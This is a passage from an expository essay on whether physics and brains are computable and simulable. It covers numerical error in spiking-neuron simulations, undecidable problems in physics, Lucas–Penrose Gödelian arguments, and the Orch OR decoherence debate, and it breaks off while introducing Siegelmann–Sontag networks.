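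In practice, voltages that narrowly cross or miss the spike threshold cause more trouble than voltages that exactly equal it. If the voltage crosses the threshold at 0.25 mV per millisecond, a numerical error of 0.01 mV shifts the spike by 0.04 ms. If it crosses at 0.005 mV per millisecond, the same error shifts the spike by 2 ms, and a slightly larger error can add or remove a spike.

Dou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical analysis for leaky-integrate-fire networks under Euler-Maruyama*, studied how much this matters in networks of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with noisy currents. The method in their title is Euler's method with random noise added at each step. They compared simulated networks with exact ones that received the same noise. For networks whose layers feed forward, and with some assumptions about how often neurons fire and approach the threshold, they proved limits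 on several kinds of error over a fixed time:

- When the two networks produce the same number of spikes, the typical error in a single run shrinks roughly as the square root of the step size.
- The chance that a neuron produces the wrong number of spikes also falls to zero as the steps get smaller, but slowly. The leading term in their estimate falls only about tenfold when the step is a hundred times smaller.
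- The error in smooth averages, such as firing rates, shrinks in proportion to the step size, so these are much easier to get right.

The group also simulated a network with nine layers of 24 neurons. Errors were larger in networks with more layers, because timing errors carried over from each layer to the next. They conclude that a time step small enough for accurate firing rates may still distort which neurons fire together, or how synapses change in response to the timing of spikes.

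In some other neuron models, the voltage rises ever faster during a spike until it reaches a cutoff, and a second variable tracks how the cell adapts to its own firing. *On the simulation of nonlinear bidimensional spiking neuron models* (2010) reports that fixed time steps can cause errors in these models large enough to change the kind of behaviour they show. The error in the adaptation variable grows without limit as the modeller raises the cutoff. Using smaller steps near a spike is a sensible remedy.

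### A wave with an uncomputable future

A threshold is a jump that a modeller puts into an equation. The wave equation has no jumps, and physicists use it for sound and light:

∂²u/∂t² = ∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y² + ∂²u/∂z²

Nevertheless, in *The wave equation with computable initial data*, Pour-El and Richards (1981) used this equation to find their exception to the pattern of computable laws. A Turing machine can calculate the height of their starting wave at every point, to any accuracy, but it cannot do the same for the wave's height at a certain point one unit of time later.

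A simplified version shows how this is possible. Suppose the starting wave is still, and its height f(r) depends only on the distance r from a centre. Waves travel inwards from every direction, and those that start at distance 1 reach the centre together at time 1. The height at the centre is then

u = f(1) + f′(1)

where f′ is the slope of the starting wave. The converging waves turn steepness into height, so anyone who wants to predict the height at the centre needs to know the slope. A computable function can have an uncomputable slope, even at a computable point, as Boche and Pohl (2022) note. A ripple can be extremely low and still be steep, if it is narrow enough.

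To exploit this, add a ripple to the starting wave for every program that halts. If the nth program halts after s steps, its ripple is

2^(−n) × 2^(−s) × sin(2^s × (r − 1))

At r = 1 this ripple has height 0 and slope 2^(−n). The longer a program takes to halt, the lower its ripple is, but the slope at r = 1 stays the same. A machine can calculate the starting wave to within 2^(−k) by running the first k programs for k steps each, because all the other ripples together change its height by at most 2^(−k). The starting wave is therefore computable, but its slope at r = 1 is the sum of 2^(−n) over every program that halts, which is the uncomputable number H. At time 1, the wave's height at the centre equals H.

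The ripples also strongly support Pitowsky's first reply, that nobody would expect such a complicated starting wave in nature. If distances are in metres, a program that halts after 100 steps needs a ripple with a wavelength of about 5 × 10⁻³⁰ metres. That is far smaller than an atom, which is about 10⁻¹⁰ metres across, and sound cannot have a wavelength shorter than the gaps between molecules.

In a mailing-list post, *non-computable waves* (2000), the mathematician Klaus Weihrauch explained why it is very unlikely that anyone could use the wave to build a computer more powerful than a Turing machine. Nobody could create the exact starting wave, because measurements can check only finitely many of its properties. An experimenter could create waves whose heights get closer and closer to those of the starting wave, but the results at time 1 might never converge, because waves with nearly the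 same heights can have very different slopes. If the experimenter matched the slopes as well, the results would converge to the uncomputable wave, but no algorithm could tell the experimenter which slopes to match.

The starting wave therefore counts as computable only if its slopes are ignored. Weihrauch and Zhong (1999), in *The Wave Propagator Is Turing Computable*, proved that a Turing machine can calculate the later wave from approximations of both the starting heights and the starting slopes. They also proved that the wave equation preserves computability under a suitable measure of closeness between waves that accounts for the overall size of the slopes. Bacho and colleagues show that the equation preserves even efficient computability when a program describes a one-dimensional wave as a sum of pure sine waves.

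The result still refutes the idea that a smooth, well-established law of physics must turn computable states into computable ones. Pitowsky concluded from this that physical processes do not necessarily preserve computability. The argument from physics depends on the laws that operate in a brain being computable, and the wave equation shows that researchers have to check this for each law and say how they measure accuracy.

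The laws that matter most for brains look much less likely to produce uncomputable results. The voltage along a simple dendrite follows the cable equation, which is the heat equation with a leak added. When heat spreads around a ring of length 1, the case Bacho and colleagues analyse, a ripple with k waves shrinks by a factor of e^(−4π²k²t) after time t, so ripples ten times finer fade a hundred times faster. The tiny ripples that carry the uncomputable number in the wave example would therefore disappear first.

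Vaughan Pratt (2008), in *Godel's First Incompleteness Theorem as it possibly relates to Physics*, cites John Baez's 1983 proof that, in quantum mechanics, the behaviour over time of any number of particles that attract and repel each other electrically is computable. Electrons and atomic nuclei are particles of this kind, and their electrical forces account for nearly all of the chemistry in a neuron. No real machine could carry out the calculation for a whole cell because it would take too long, even though an algorithm exists.

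## Which questions about a physical system are undecidable, and does that block simulation?

No algorithm can answer certain questions about moving particles and quantum materials, but a computer can still simulate them. The undecidable questions concern an unlimited future or an unlimited size, while a simulation only has to compute what a system of a given size does over a given time. The clearest example of an undecidable question is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop.

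### The halting problem

A program is a piece of text, so one program can take the text of another as its input. Turing's proof that the halting problem is undecidable relies on this. In modern terms it goes as follows:

1. Suppose someone has written a program called Checker that is always right. Given any program and an input for it, Checker prints "halts" if the program would eventually stop on that input and "runs forever" if it would not.
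2. Use Checker to write another program, called Contrary. Given the text of a program P, Contrary runs Checker to find out whether P would halt with its own text as input. If Checker prints "halts", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If Checker prints "runs forever", Contrary stops.
3. Give Contrary its own text. If Checker prints "halts", Contrary loops forever, so Checker is wrong. If Checker prints "runs forever", Contrary stops, so Checker is wrong again.

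Checker therefore cannot always be right, and the same argument defeats any other program that someone proposes for the job.

The undecidability proof does not identify a particular program for which nobody could ever work out whether it stops. For example, a program could search for whole numbers that violate Fermat's last theorem and stop if it found them. In 1990 nobody knew whether it would stop. Andrew Wiles later proved the theorem, so we now know it would run forever.

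The proof also doesn't prevent anyone from running a program, including Contrary. Running a program for a million steps shows whether it halts within that many steps. If a program halts, running it will eventually show this, but running it can never show that it will go on forever, because someone watching can't rule out that it will halt at a later step.

Rice's theorem, proved by Henry Rice in 1953, extends undecidability far beyond halting. It states that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. For example, suppose we add a last line that prints "Hello World" to a program that otherwise prints nothing. The new program prints this only if the original one halts, so an algorithm that could always predict whether a program prints "Hello World" would solve the halting problem. *Undecidability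 in Physics* (Perales-Eceiza, Cubitt and colleagues, 2024) points out that a perfect antivirus program is impossible for the same reason.

These results depend on unlimited memory. A computer with one kilobyte of memory in all has 2^8192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits. If it is still running after that many steps, it must have been in the same state twice, so it will repeat itself forever. An algorithm can therefore solve the halting problem for this computer by counting its steps, although no real machine could count that far.

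### A particle that computes

Physicists usually prove that a question about a physical system is undecidable by showing that the system can act as a computer, so that answering the question would solve the halting problem. *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (Moore, 1990) does this for a single particle bouncing between mirrors.

Moore's particle repeatedly passes through a flat square, and the digits of its position store the tape of a Turing machine. In binary, one coordinate holds the symbols to the left of the machine's head and the other holds those to the right. Doubling a binary fraction moves its digits one place to the left, so 0.011 becomes 0.11. Curved mirrors can therefore simulate moving the head along the tape by doubling one coordinate and halving the other. Other reflections change the few digits next to the head. A finite number of mirrors is enough,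 because the machine's rules depend on only a few digits at a time. Quanta Magazine (2025) compared the device to a pinball machine that could calculate digits of π or choose a chess move, depending on where someone put the bumpers.

One region of the square corresponds to the machine's halting state. The particle enters this region if and only if the machine halts, so no algorithm can tell for every starting point whether the particle will enter it, even if the starting point is known exactly. Moore also showed that no algorithm can always tell whether the particle's path is periodic.

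An ordinary chaotic system is hard to predict because small errors in measuring its starting state grow. In a standard example that Moore used, predicting the state t steps ahead takes about t digits of the starting position, and anyone who has those digits can look up the answer. For Moore's particle, even knowing the starting state exactly does not provide an answer about the whole future.

Pitowsky's question of whether the solar system is stable also concerns the whole future, as does the question of whether a motion is periodic, meaning that it repeats forever at a fixed interval. Nobody has proved that the stability of the solar system is undecidable, but Moore thought it plausible that three bodies attracting one another could behave in a similarly complex way.

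Moore's proof requires the particle's position to be infinitely precise. Copeland and Shagrir report Pitowsky's calculation that predicting the position after k rounds to within half the square's width requires knowing the starting position to within 2^−(k+1) of that width. For a square one metre wide, the required precision is finer than an atom after about 33 rounds. Real mirrors are made of atoms, so they could not bounce a particle that accurately. With limited precision, the particle's position can encode only a finite tape, and the proof no longer applies.

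### Materials with an undecidable property

The best-known undecidable problem in physics is about the spectral gap, an ordinary property of materials that strongly affects how they behave at low temperatures. A quantum material's state of lowest energy is called its ground state. The material is "gapped" if exciting it out of this state always takes at least some fixed amount of energy, however large the sample. It is "gapless" if the possible energies above the ground state form a continuous range as the sample grows without limit.

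Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, proved that no algorithm can determine, from a description of how neighbouring particles interact, whether every such material is gapped or gapless. They designed a family of materials, one for each whole number n, that are flat grids of particles with the same interactions everywhere:

- The ground state encodes the entire history of a Turing machine running on the input n.
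- A pattern of interlocking squares covers the grid, with sides in every power of four. Each square contains its own copy of the machine, and the size of the square limits the length of the tape.
- Reaching the halting state costs a little energy. If the machine halts, every square that is large enough pays this cost, so the total grows with the grid. If it never halts, no square pays.
- A further set of interactions makes the material gapped if these costs build up and gapless if they do not.

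Anyone who could always tell whether these materials are gapped could therefore solve the halting problem.

The gap of any finite grid is computable, because a finite table of numbers describes all of its possible energies. It is harder to predict what happens as the grid grows. A material may look gapless at every size anyone has checked, then suddenly become gapped when the squares are large enough for the machine to halt. No algorithm can work out this threshold for every material. If one could, anyone could simulate a grid of that size and see whether the machine had halted.

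Some of these quantities can still be approximated from one side. The bulk spectral gap is the gap inside an infinite material, away from any edges. *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (2026) presents an algorithm whose upper bounds on this gap converge to the true value, and a proof that no algorithm can do the same with lower bounds. If the gap is zero, the upper bounds will approach zero. But bounds that have stayed large so far might still fall later, just as a program that is still running might still halt.

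Cubitt and colleagues acknowledge that their materials are highly artificial and that they do not know whether the result survives small changes to the interactions. *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (Castilla-Castellano and Lucia, 2026) shows that it does not in a one-dimensional version, a chain that special marker particles divide into segments, each with its own copy of the machine. The energy of a marker almost exactly cancels the energy of its segment, leaving a bonus that is less than 10^−308 of the basic unit of energy for a segment of ten particles.

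Castilla-Castellano and Lucia proved that adding any fixed penalty to each marker, however small, makes the problem decidable. The penalty outweighs the bonus for every segment beyond a certain length, so checking chains up to that length is enough. No real material could have interactions accurate to 308 decimal places. It is unclear whether the two-dimensional result is similarly fragile, but Castilla-Castellano and Lucia do not expect such a simple change to disrupt its rigid pattern of squares.

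Perales-Eceiza and colleagues conclude that an undecidable problem "must necessarily conceal an infinite somewhere". The halting problem needs unlimited memory, Moore's particle needs infinite precision, and the spectral gap problem needs a sample that grows without limit. They regard undecidability as a feature of the mathematical model, because a measurement on a real sample always gives a result.

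### What this means for a simulated brain

A computer can calculate what state a network of model neurons will be in after 100 ms, within a given error, by simulating it forward from its current state in small enough time steps. But there may be no method that determines, for every network, whether it will *ever* reach a certain state. If a network never does, running the simulation may never show this.

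Many questions about a brain come in such pairs:

| Question with a limit | Question without a limit |
|---|---|
| What will each voltage be after 100 ms, to within 0.1 mV? | Will the network ever reach this pattern of voltages? |
| Will this pattern of firing repeat within the next hour? | Will the network ever settle into a repeating cycle? |
| Will a seizure start in the model this year? | Would a seizure ever start if the model ran forever? |

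Some questions with no time limit are decidable. A leaky neuron with a steady input settles towards a known voltage, so we can work out its whole future. A network of on-or-off neurons that follows fixed rules and receives no outside input has a finite number of states, so it must eventually repeat itself. With 300 such neurons, that could take up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps. Questions about the network's future are therefore decidable, but answering them may be intractable in the worst case.

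For a question to be undecidable, the network would need unlimited memory. Infinitely precise voltages could provide it, because the digits of a single voltage could store an endless tape, as the position of Moore's particle does. But a real neuron's voltage varies over about 100 mV. If noise blurs differences smaller than about 1 mV, the voltage has only about 100 distinguishable levels, enough to store fewer than seven bits. Billions of neurons and synapses can store vastly more, but still a finite amount.

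A human life is also finite, so asking whether a person's brain will ever reach some state means asking whether it will do so within that lifetime. A century is about three trillion milliseconds, and a computer could in principle run the model for all of it. Whether the run would match what that particular brain does is a separate problem, which depends on chaos and noise.

Some questions remain undecidable even with a time limit, because a voltage can just touch its threshold. Suppose a modeller wants to know whether a voltage will come within 0.1 mV of a target during the next hour. If its closest approach is exactly 0.1 mV, computing more digits may never settle the question. The modeller can avoid this problem by accepting a slightly looser answer. The computer calculates the closest approach to within 0.004 mV. If the result is below 0.105 mV, it reports that the voltage comes within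 0.11 mV. Otherwise, it reports that the voltage does not come within 0.1 mV. The report is true either way, and the 0.01 mV difference is far too small to matter to a neuron.

Noise can remove undecidability too. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues describe a game in which two players who cannot communicate share quantum particles that help them coordinate their answers. In general, no algorithm can approximate their best chance of winning. If the particles are subject to a certain kind of noise, an algorithm can approximate it, although it may be extremely slow. Researchers do not yet know which other undecidable problems in physics become decidable with realistic noise.

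The spectral gap does matter in practice for people who build brain models, because a system can change abruptly at a size nobody predicted. So tests on networks of a thousand, ten thousand and a hundred thousand neurons might not show what happens with 86 billion. There is no evidence that brains behave like Cubitt's materials, but a modeller who wants to be sure has to simulate the full network.

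### When there is no shortcut

Even a question with a time limit can take a lot of computation to answer, because there may be no quicker way than going through every step. Stephen Wolfram calls such a process computationally irreducible. The leaky neuron with a steady input is reducible, because its formula gives the voltage after ten hours with no more work than after ten milliseconds. According to Moore, his particle is irreducible in Wolfram's sense, and the best anyone can do is simulate the system and watch.

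A variation on the halting proof shows that no program can predict what every other program will print after n steps while taking far fewer than n steps itself. If one could, someone could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and prints the opposite of the prediction, all within n steps, so the prediction would be wrong. *The Slowdown Theorem* (Gorard, 2018) uses this type of argument, called diagonalisation, to show that some physical systems are computationally irreducible. One example is a machine that performs an experiment in which a particle scatters off a sharp wedge.

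A computationally irreducible system can still be simulated, because irreducibility means that step-by-step simulation is the best available method. Nobody has proved that a brain is irreducible, but if it is, predicting what someone will do would require a computer that runs through the steps faster than their brain does. The 2024 Fudan model took about ten hours to simulate five minutes. At that speed, even a perfectly accurate model would be useless for forecasting, but a scientist could still use it to study how a thought or a seizure develops.

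Some features of a system may be predictable without a full simulation even if its details are not. Engineers can calculate the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. Similarly, a modeller might be able to predict the average firing rate in a brain region without simulating every spike.

### Does undecidability mean the universe can't be simulated?

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) draw a much stronger conclusion in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*. They argue that our universe is "definitely not a simulation", meaning that we don't live inside someone else's computer. If they are right that physics cannot be simulated, that also undermines the argument from physics that a computer could simulate a brain.

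Their argument has four main steps:

1. A complete theory of physics would consist of a finite list of axioms and some algorithmic rules for deriving results from them. Space and time themselves would be among the results.
2. Such a theory would include arithmetic, so Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies to it. If the theory is consistent, there are true statements that it cannot prove. Related theorems by Alfred Tarski and Gregory Chaitin limit it further.
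3. Reality must nevertheless settle these truths, so a full account of it needs something non-algorithmic. Faizal and colleagues add a "truth predicate" to the theory, a rule that marks statements as true even though no algorithm could identify all of them.
4. A computer simulation is algorithmic, so it would leave out the truths that depend on this addition.

A computer doesn't need to prove everything about a system to simulate it. *Provability vs. Execution* (Redden, 2025) illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. No algorithm can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. But a laptop can run the game, because each step only requires counting neighbours.

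The same is true of a universe that follows algorithmic rules. A process in it could go on forever even if its inhabitants might never be able to prove that it will. Using Rice's theorem, Wolpert finds that many questions about simulated universes are undecidable, but he argues in the same paper that such simulations are possible.

Undecidability would block simulation only if a physical system's change from one moment to the next depended on the answer to an undecidable question. As Redden notes, this would be hypercomputation, and nobody has found any evidence of it. He also attributes the lack of working hypercomputers to the Church–Turing thesis, which does not rule them out, but his argument does not need that claim.

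Faizal and colleagues treat undecidable properties such as the spectral gap as evidence that the truth predicate operates in nature. But the spectral gap is undecidable only across infinitely many materials in the limit of unlimited size, and every experiment uses a finite sample. Wolpert similarly writes that nobody can measure these undecidable properties in an experiment, so they do not conflict with the physical Church–Turing thesis. Faizal and colleagues also suggest that some unprovable truths correspond to the detailed states of black holes, but they do not derive this from a theory of black holes.

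The last step of their argument is sound. If a truth predicate that no algorithm can reproduce affected what happens in the world, no computer could simulate the world correctly. But they add this predicate to their theory by assumption, so the conclusion is only as strong as the assumption. They support it partly with the controversial claim that human mathematicians can recognise truths that no algorithm can.

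### Does undecidability spread to a system's parts?

Bulin (2025) argues in *Systemic Constraints of Undecidability* that if a system is undecidable, any part it depends on is undecidable too. This would affect brain models more directly. If the brain were undecidable, a model built from simulated neurons could fail because the neurons themselves were undecidable.

Bulin's theorem concerns a system A with a part B. For each input x, the output of the system must satisfy

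f_A(x) = z(f_B(x), ψ(x))

Here f_B(x) is the output of the part, ψ(x) is everything else that contributes to the result, and z combines the two. Both ψ and z are computable. The theorem is that if f_A is uncomputable, so is f_B. The proof is correct. If f_B were computable, a computer could calculate f_B(x) and ψ(x) and combine them, which would make f_A computable.

But the theorem applies to very few real parts, because it assumes that everything except B is computable and that the system uses B's output only once. In the Game of Life, the rule for a single cell is computable, and the game could not run without it. Whether a pattern will ever settle down is still undecidable, because the answer may depend on applying the rule an unlimited number of times. Similarly, the head of a Turing machine follows a short table of rules, but whether the machine will ever halt is undecidable.

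Bulin also claims that no model built from parts can fully resolve or even approximate the behaviour of an undecidable system without being incomputable itself. The Game of Life is a counterexample if "behaviour" means what the system does over any finite time. A laptop can reproduce the game exactly, for as many steps as anyone wants, by applying the rule to each cell.

If every part of a system follows a computable rule and the parts interact in a computable way, then the system's state after any finite number of steps is computable. So if a brain does something uncomputable within a human lifetime, there must be something uncomputable in its parts, in how they interact, or in the signals it receives from outside.

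## Does the brain do anything that cannot be computed?

Nobody has found anything the brain does that a computer could not, in principle, compute. Some philosophers and physicists think there must be something and have looked for it in mathematical insight, quantum effects inside cells and infinitely precise connections between neurons. Randomness is uncomputable in one sense, but it does not stop a computer from simulating a brain.

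### Gödel's theorem and the mind

A formal system is a set of axioms with exact rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 Gödel showed how to write, for any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, a sentence G(F) that in effect states "F does not prove this sentence". If F proved G(F), it would also prove the opposite, because F can check its own proofs. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G(F), and G(F) is true because that is what it states.

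The philosopher John Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used this to argue that no machine can be an adequate model of a mind:

1. A machine has a finite number of starting assumptions and types of operation, so the arithmetical statements it can produce are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, the machine cannot produce G(F).
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G(F) is true.
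4. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot.

An engineer could add G(F) to the machine's axioms, but the result is a different machine with a new Gödel sentence. Even a machine with a rule for endlessly adding Gödel sentences has a further sentence it cannot produce. Lucas compares the debate to a game in which his opponent must first name a particular machine, and Lucas then finds something it cannot do.

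He accepted that a machine might outdo people in nearly every respect, and that engineers could build one to simulate any particular piece of human behaviour. He denied only that a single machine could simulate all of it, much as every number has a larger one but no number is larger than all the others.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* reports that Boyer objected in 1983 that a program could contain everything a person ever says. Lucas replied that a model has to capture what a living person could do, as well as what they happen to do before they die. That is a fair reply to a program that only stores a transcript. But the number of different questions that someone could read in a lifetime is finite, so some program gives the same answers as that person to all of them. Lucas's conclusion therefore applies, at most, to an idealised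 mathematician with unlimited time, and not to a human brain with a finite life.

### Can we know that we are consistent?

Lucas's argument also fails for the idealised mathematician, because of its third step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true. Feferman (1995) points out in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* that ordinary arithmetic can prove this conditional statement, so a machine can prove it too. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) sets out both incompleteness theorems in a form that a computer can check line by line. A person has an advantage over the machine only if they also know that F is consistent, which, by Gödel's second theorem, a consistent F cannot prove about itself.

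Mathematicians are confident that basic arithmetic is consistent, but the system that matters here is the one that matches all of a person's mathematical reasoning. Suppose scientists had a perfect simulation of Lucas's brain, and let F contain every arithmetical statement that the simulated Lucas would ever firmly assert. If someone showed the real Lucas G(F), he could say that it is true provided he never firmly asserts a contradiction. He might well believe that he never does, but he could not prove it. The simulated Lucas would be in the same position.

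The philosopher Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that such a system might be so complicated that no one could understand it, let alone write out its Gödel sentence. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help. Their help might make it possible to write the sentence, but it would not show that the system is consistent.

In reply to the point about consistency, Lucas said that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they correct when they notice them. He argued that a truly inconsistent machine could prove anything, whereas people will not assert just anything. He also thought that people have to assume their own consistency to think at all.

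However, a contradiction could be hidden in someone's reasoning without ever leading them to absurd conclusions. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which seemed like common sense until logicians found that it was contradictory. Mathematicians also accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the error. Even if we have to assume that we are consistent, we could be wrong. According to *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025), the core objection in this debate is that people cannot be certain that their own reasoning is sound.

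There are also sentences that a particular person cannot consistently assert. In 1962 C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, and if he can never consistently assert it, it is true. Everyone else can assert it without contradicting themselves, but that does not show that their minds work on different principles from his.

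Gödel drew a weaker conclusion from his theorem than Lucas did. In a 1951 lecture he said that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are mathematical problems that nobody can ever solve. Lucas thought Gödel privately rejected the second option, but the theorem does not rule it out.

### Penrose's version

Penrose revived the argument in two books, and the second, *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), contains two versions of it. Chalmers (1995) examines both in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*.

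The first version is that no formal system we could know to be sound captures our mathematical reasoning. A sound system proves only true statements. Chalmers agrees, but thinks our reasoning could still follow a sound system that we cannot recognise as sound. Penrose replies that we could recognise it by checking each axiom and rule. That might work for a simple list of axioms, but a simulation of a whole brain would be an enormous computation that takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". Nobody could tell by inspecting it whether its answers were always right.

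Penrose's second version avoids this problem because it does not require anyone to inspect F:

1. Suppose that I am the formal system F, and that I know this.
2. I know that I am sound, so F is sound. Adding the true statement "I am F" gives a larger sound system, F′.
3. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
5. But I am now equivalent to F′, since I am F with the added knowledge that I am F. This is a contradiction, so I was not F.

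Strictly, this would show only that I cannot *know* that I am F. Even so, it would mean scientists could never discover which program a mathematician's reasoning follows.

Chalmers found that the trouble comes from the claim to know that we are sound. He uses an idea from Daryl McCullough to show that this claim leads to a contradiction even without any reference to computers. Suppose a thinker is certain that their firm beliefs never contradict each other, and consider the sentence S, "I do not firmly believe S".

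- If the thinker firmly believed S, they would also notice that they believed it, which contradicts S. They would then have contradictory beliefs.
- The thinker is certain that this never happens, so they conclude that they do not believe S.
- That is what S states, so they now firmly believe S, and their beliefs contradict each other after all.

The same contradiction would arise for a thinker with an immaterial soul or an uncomputable brain. It is therefore a reason to give up the claim that anyone can be completely certain of their own soundness, not the claim that mathematicians are computers.

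Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, found a further difficulty with Penrose's second argument. It needs a notion of truth that applies to statements about truth itself, and logicians have to handle such notions carefully to avoid paradoxes like "this sentence is false".

Feferman agreed with Penrose's conclusion and found it extremely implausible that the mind is a computer, but he thought Penrose's argument did nothing to support that view. He also listed many technical errors in Penrose's book, although he did not think correcting them would change the argument much.

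A more recent paper, *Provability of Consistency* (2026), disputes an assumption that both sides usually share, that a formal system cannot verify its own consistency. According to the paper, the formula Gödel used demands more than consistency requires, and arithmetic can verify in its own terms that its actual derivations contain no contradiction. If that is right, machines do not have the limitation that Lucas and Penrose relied on. The objections above do not depend on this claim.

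In *Can we debug the Universe?*, Syropoulos (2009) makes a cruder argument from mathematics. He claims that Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem shows that minds can do what no Turing machine can, because a machine would have to check infinitely many numbers. He says the same about the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers. But a machine can look for a proof, as Wiles did, instead of checking every number. A proof is a finite text, so a program that checks all possible texts in order will eventually find any formal proof that exists.

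Computers have proved statements that cover infinitely many cases. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, which concerns an infinite family of algebraic structures and had been open since the 1930s. AI systems produced many more computer-checked proofs in 2026. Such proofs refute Syropoulos's claim about what computers can settle, but they do not refute Lucas, who said only that for each machine there is at least one truth it cannot prove.

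### Quantum effects in microtubules

Penrose concluded from his argument that the brain must use some uncomputable physics. The known laws of physics did not seem to include any, so he looked to a future theory that would combine quantum physics with gravity.

A quantum object can be in a superposition, a combination of two or more states, such as being in two places. Measuring it yields only one of those states, a change called collapse. Standard quantum theory gives the probability of each result. Penrose proposed that a superposition also collapses by itself once the gravitational effects of its states differ enough, which he calls objective reduction.

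Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this happens in microtubules, the hollow protein cylinders that form part of a cell's internal skeleton. Their walls are made of tubulin, a protein that can switch between shapes. In the theory, called orchestrated objective reduction or "Orch OR", tubulin molecules enter a superposition and carry out a quantum computation together. The superposition then collapses, which affects how neurons behave. It collapses sooner when more tubulin takes part. In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński give the example of a billion tubulin molecules, whose superposition would collapse after about half a second. About a thousand neurons would contain enough tubulin for this if a tenth of it took part.

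Orch OR combines several claims that have different consequences for simulation. If microtubules were ordinary quantum computers, a Turing machine could still simulate them, though perhaps impractically slowly. If gravity also made their superpositions collapse at random, a computer could calculate the probabilities. Simulation would be impossible in principle only if, as Penrose believes, the result of each collapse is neither random nor computable. Hameroff (1998) contrasts this with ordinary quantum computers, in which the surroundings cause the collapse and introduce randomness.

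Penrose's main reason for thinking collapse is uncomputable is his argument from Gödel's theorem. Chalmers notes that readers who reject that argument have little reason to accept that physics is uncomputable. Some people raise a different objection, that consciousness depends on quantum effects even if those effects are computable. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, list this separately from the claim that minds do something uncomputable.

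### How long could a superposition last in a brain?

Most of the scientific debate has been about whether quantum superpositions could last long enough in a warm, wet brain to matter. Each time a water molecule or charged atom bumps into an object in superposition, it carries away information about where the object is, and the superposition becomes less useful for quantum computation. This is called decoherence, and engineers often cool quantum computers to extremely low temperatures to prevent it.

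Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how quickly decoherence would occur in a neuron that was both firing and not firing. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions (charged sodium atoms) enter the axon through a membrane about 10 nanometres thick, so in the superposition each of these ions would be both inside and outside. At body temperature, a single collision would locate an ion to within about 0.03 nanometres, which is precise enough to determine which side of the membrane it is on. With a million ions, the first collision would come after about 10⁻²⁰ seconds.

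Tegmark also found that superpositions of electrical disturbances travelling along microtubules would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds. The relevant processes in neurons take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, at least ten billion times longer. He concluded that there is nothing fundamentally wrong with simulating neurons using classical physics.

Hagan and colleagues agree with Tegmark about firing neurons, and point out that Orch OR does not need them to be in superposition. But they dispute his figure for microtubules:

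- Tegmark's moving disturbance is not part of Orch OR, which is about the shapes of individual tubulin molecules.
- He assumed that the two states were 24 nanometres apart. In Orch OR the separation is about the width of an atomic nucleus, some ten million times smaller, and in Tegmark's formula a smaller separation means a longer-lasting superposition.
- His formula implies that superpositions last longer at higher temperatures, which is the opposite of what physicists observe.

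With their corrections, they calculate that superpositions would last between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds. They reach a hundredth to a tenth of a second only by including further protection from ordered water around the microtubules and a gel of the protein actin. These additions are much more speculative than the corrections to Tegmark's model.

Another recalculation, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, gives 10⁻⁹ seconds for one kind of interaction and only 10⁻¹⁶ for another, so the estimates for microtubules differ enormously. *Experimental motivation and empirical consistency in minimal no-collapse quantum mechanics* reasonably concludes that the result for neurons is much better established than any for microtubules. Still, the burden of proof is on the theory's supporters. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007), a review by sceptical physicists, rates the case for quantum effects in the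 brain as the weakest in biology because of decoherence.

In 2024 Khan and colleagues gave rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, and found that the rats took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. Supporters of Orch OR see this as evidence for the theory, since they think anaesthetics work by disturbing quantum forces inside proteins. The result does suggest that microtubules play some part in anaesthesia. But neurons also use microtubules to transport materials, so the drug could have changed how the neurons work in many ways that don't involve quantum effects.

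In the same year, Babcock and colleagues reported that networks of the amino acid tryptophan in microtubules emit ultraviolet light collectively, a quantum effect that survives at room temperature. Neither group observed a superposition of tubulin lasting milliseconds or tested whether collapse is uncomputable. An experiment probably could not test uncomputability directly, because every finite list of results is computable.

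The brain uses some quantum effects. For instance, cells in the retina can respond to a single particle of light. A modeller can handle this by giving the cell the right probability of responding.

### Neural networks with infinitely precise weights

In 1994 the computer scientists Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag described simple neural networks that can do more than any Turing machine. In their networks, each artificial neuron has an activity x between 0 and 1. At each step, a neuron multiplies the activities of the others by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results along with any input, and applies a function σ:

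xᵢ(t+1) = σ(Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + Σⱼ bᵢⱼ uⱼ(t) + cᵢ)

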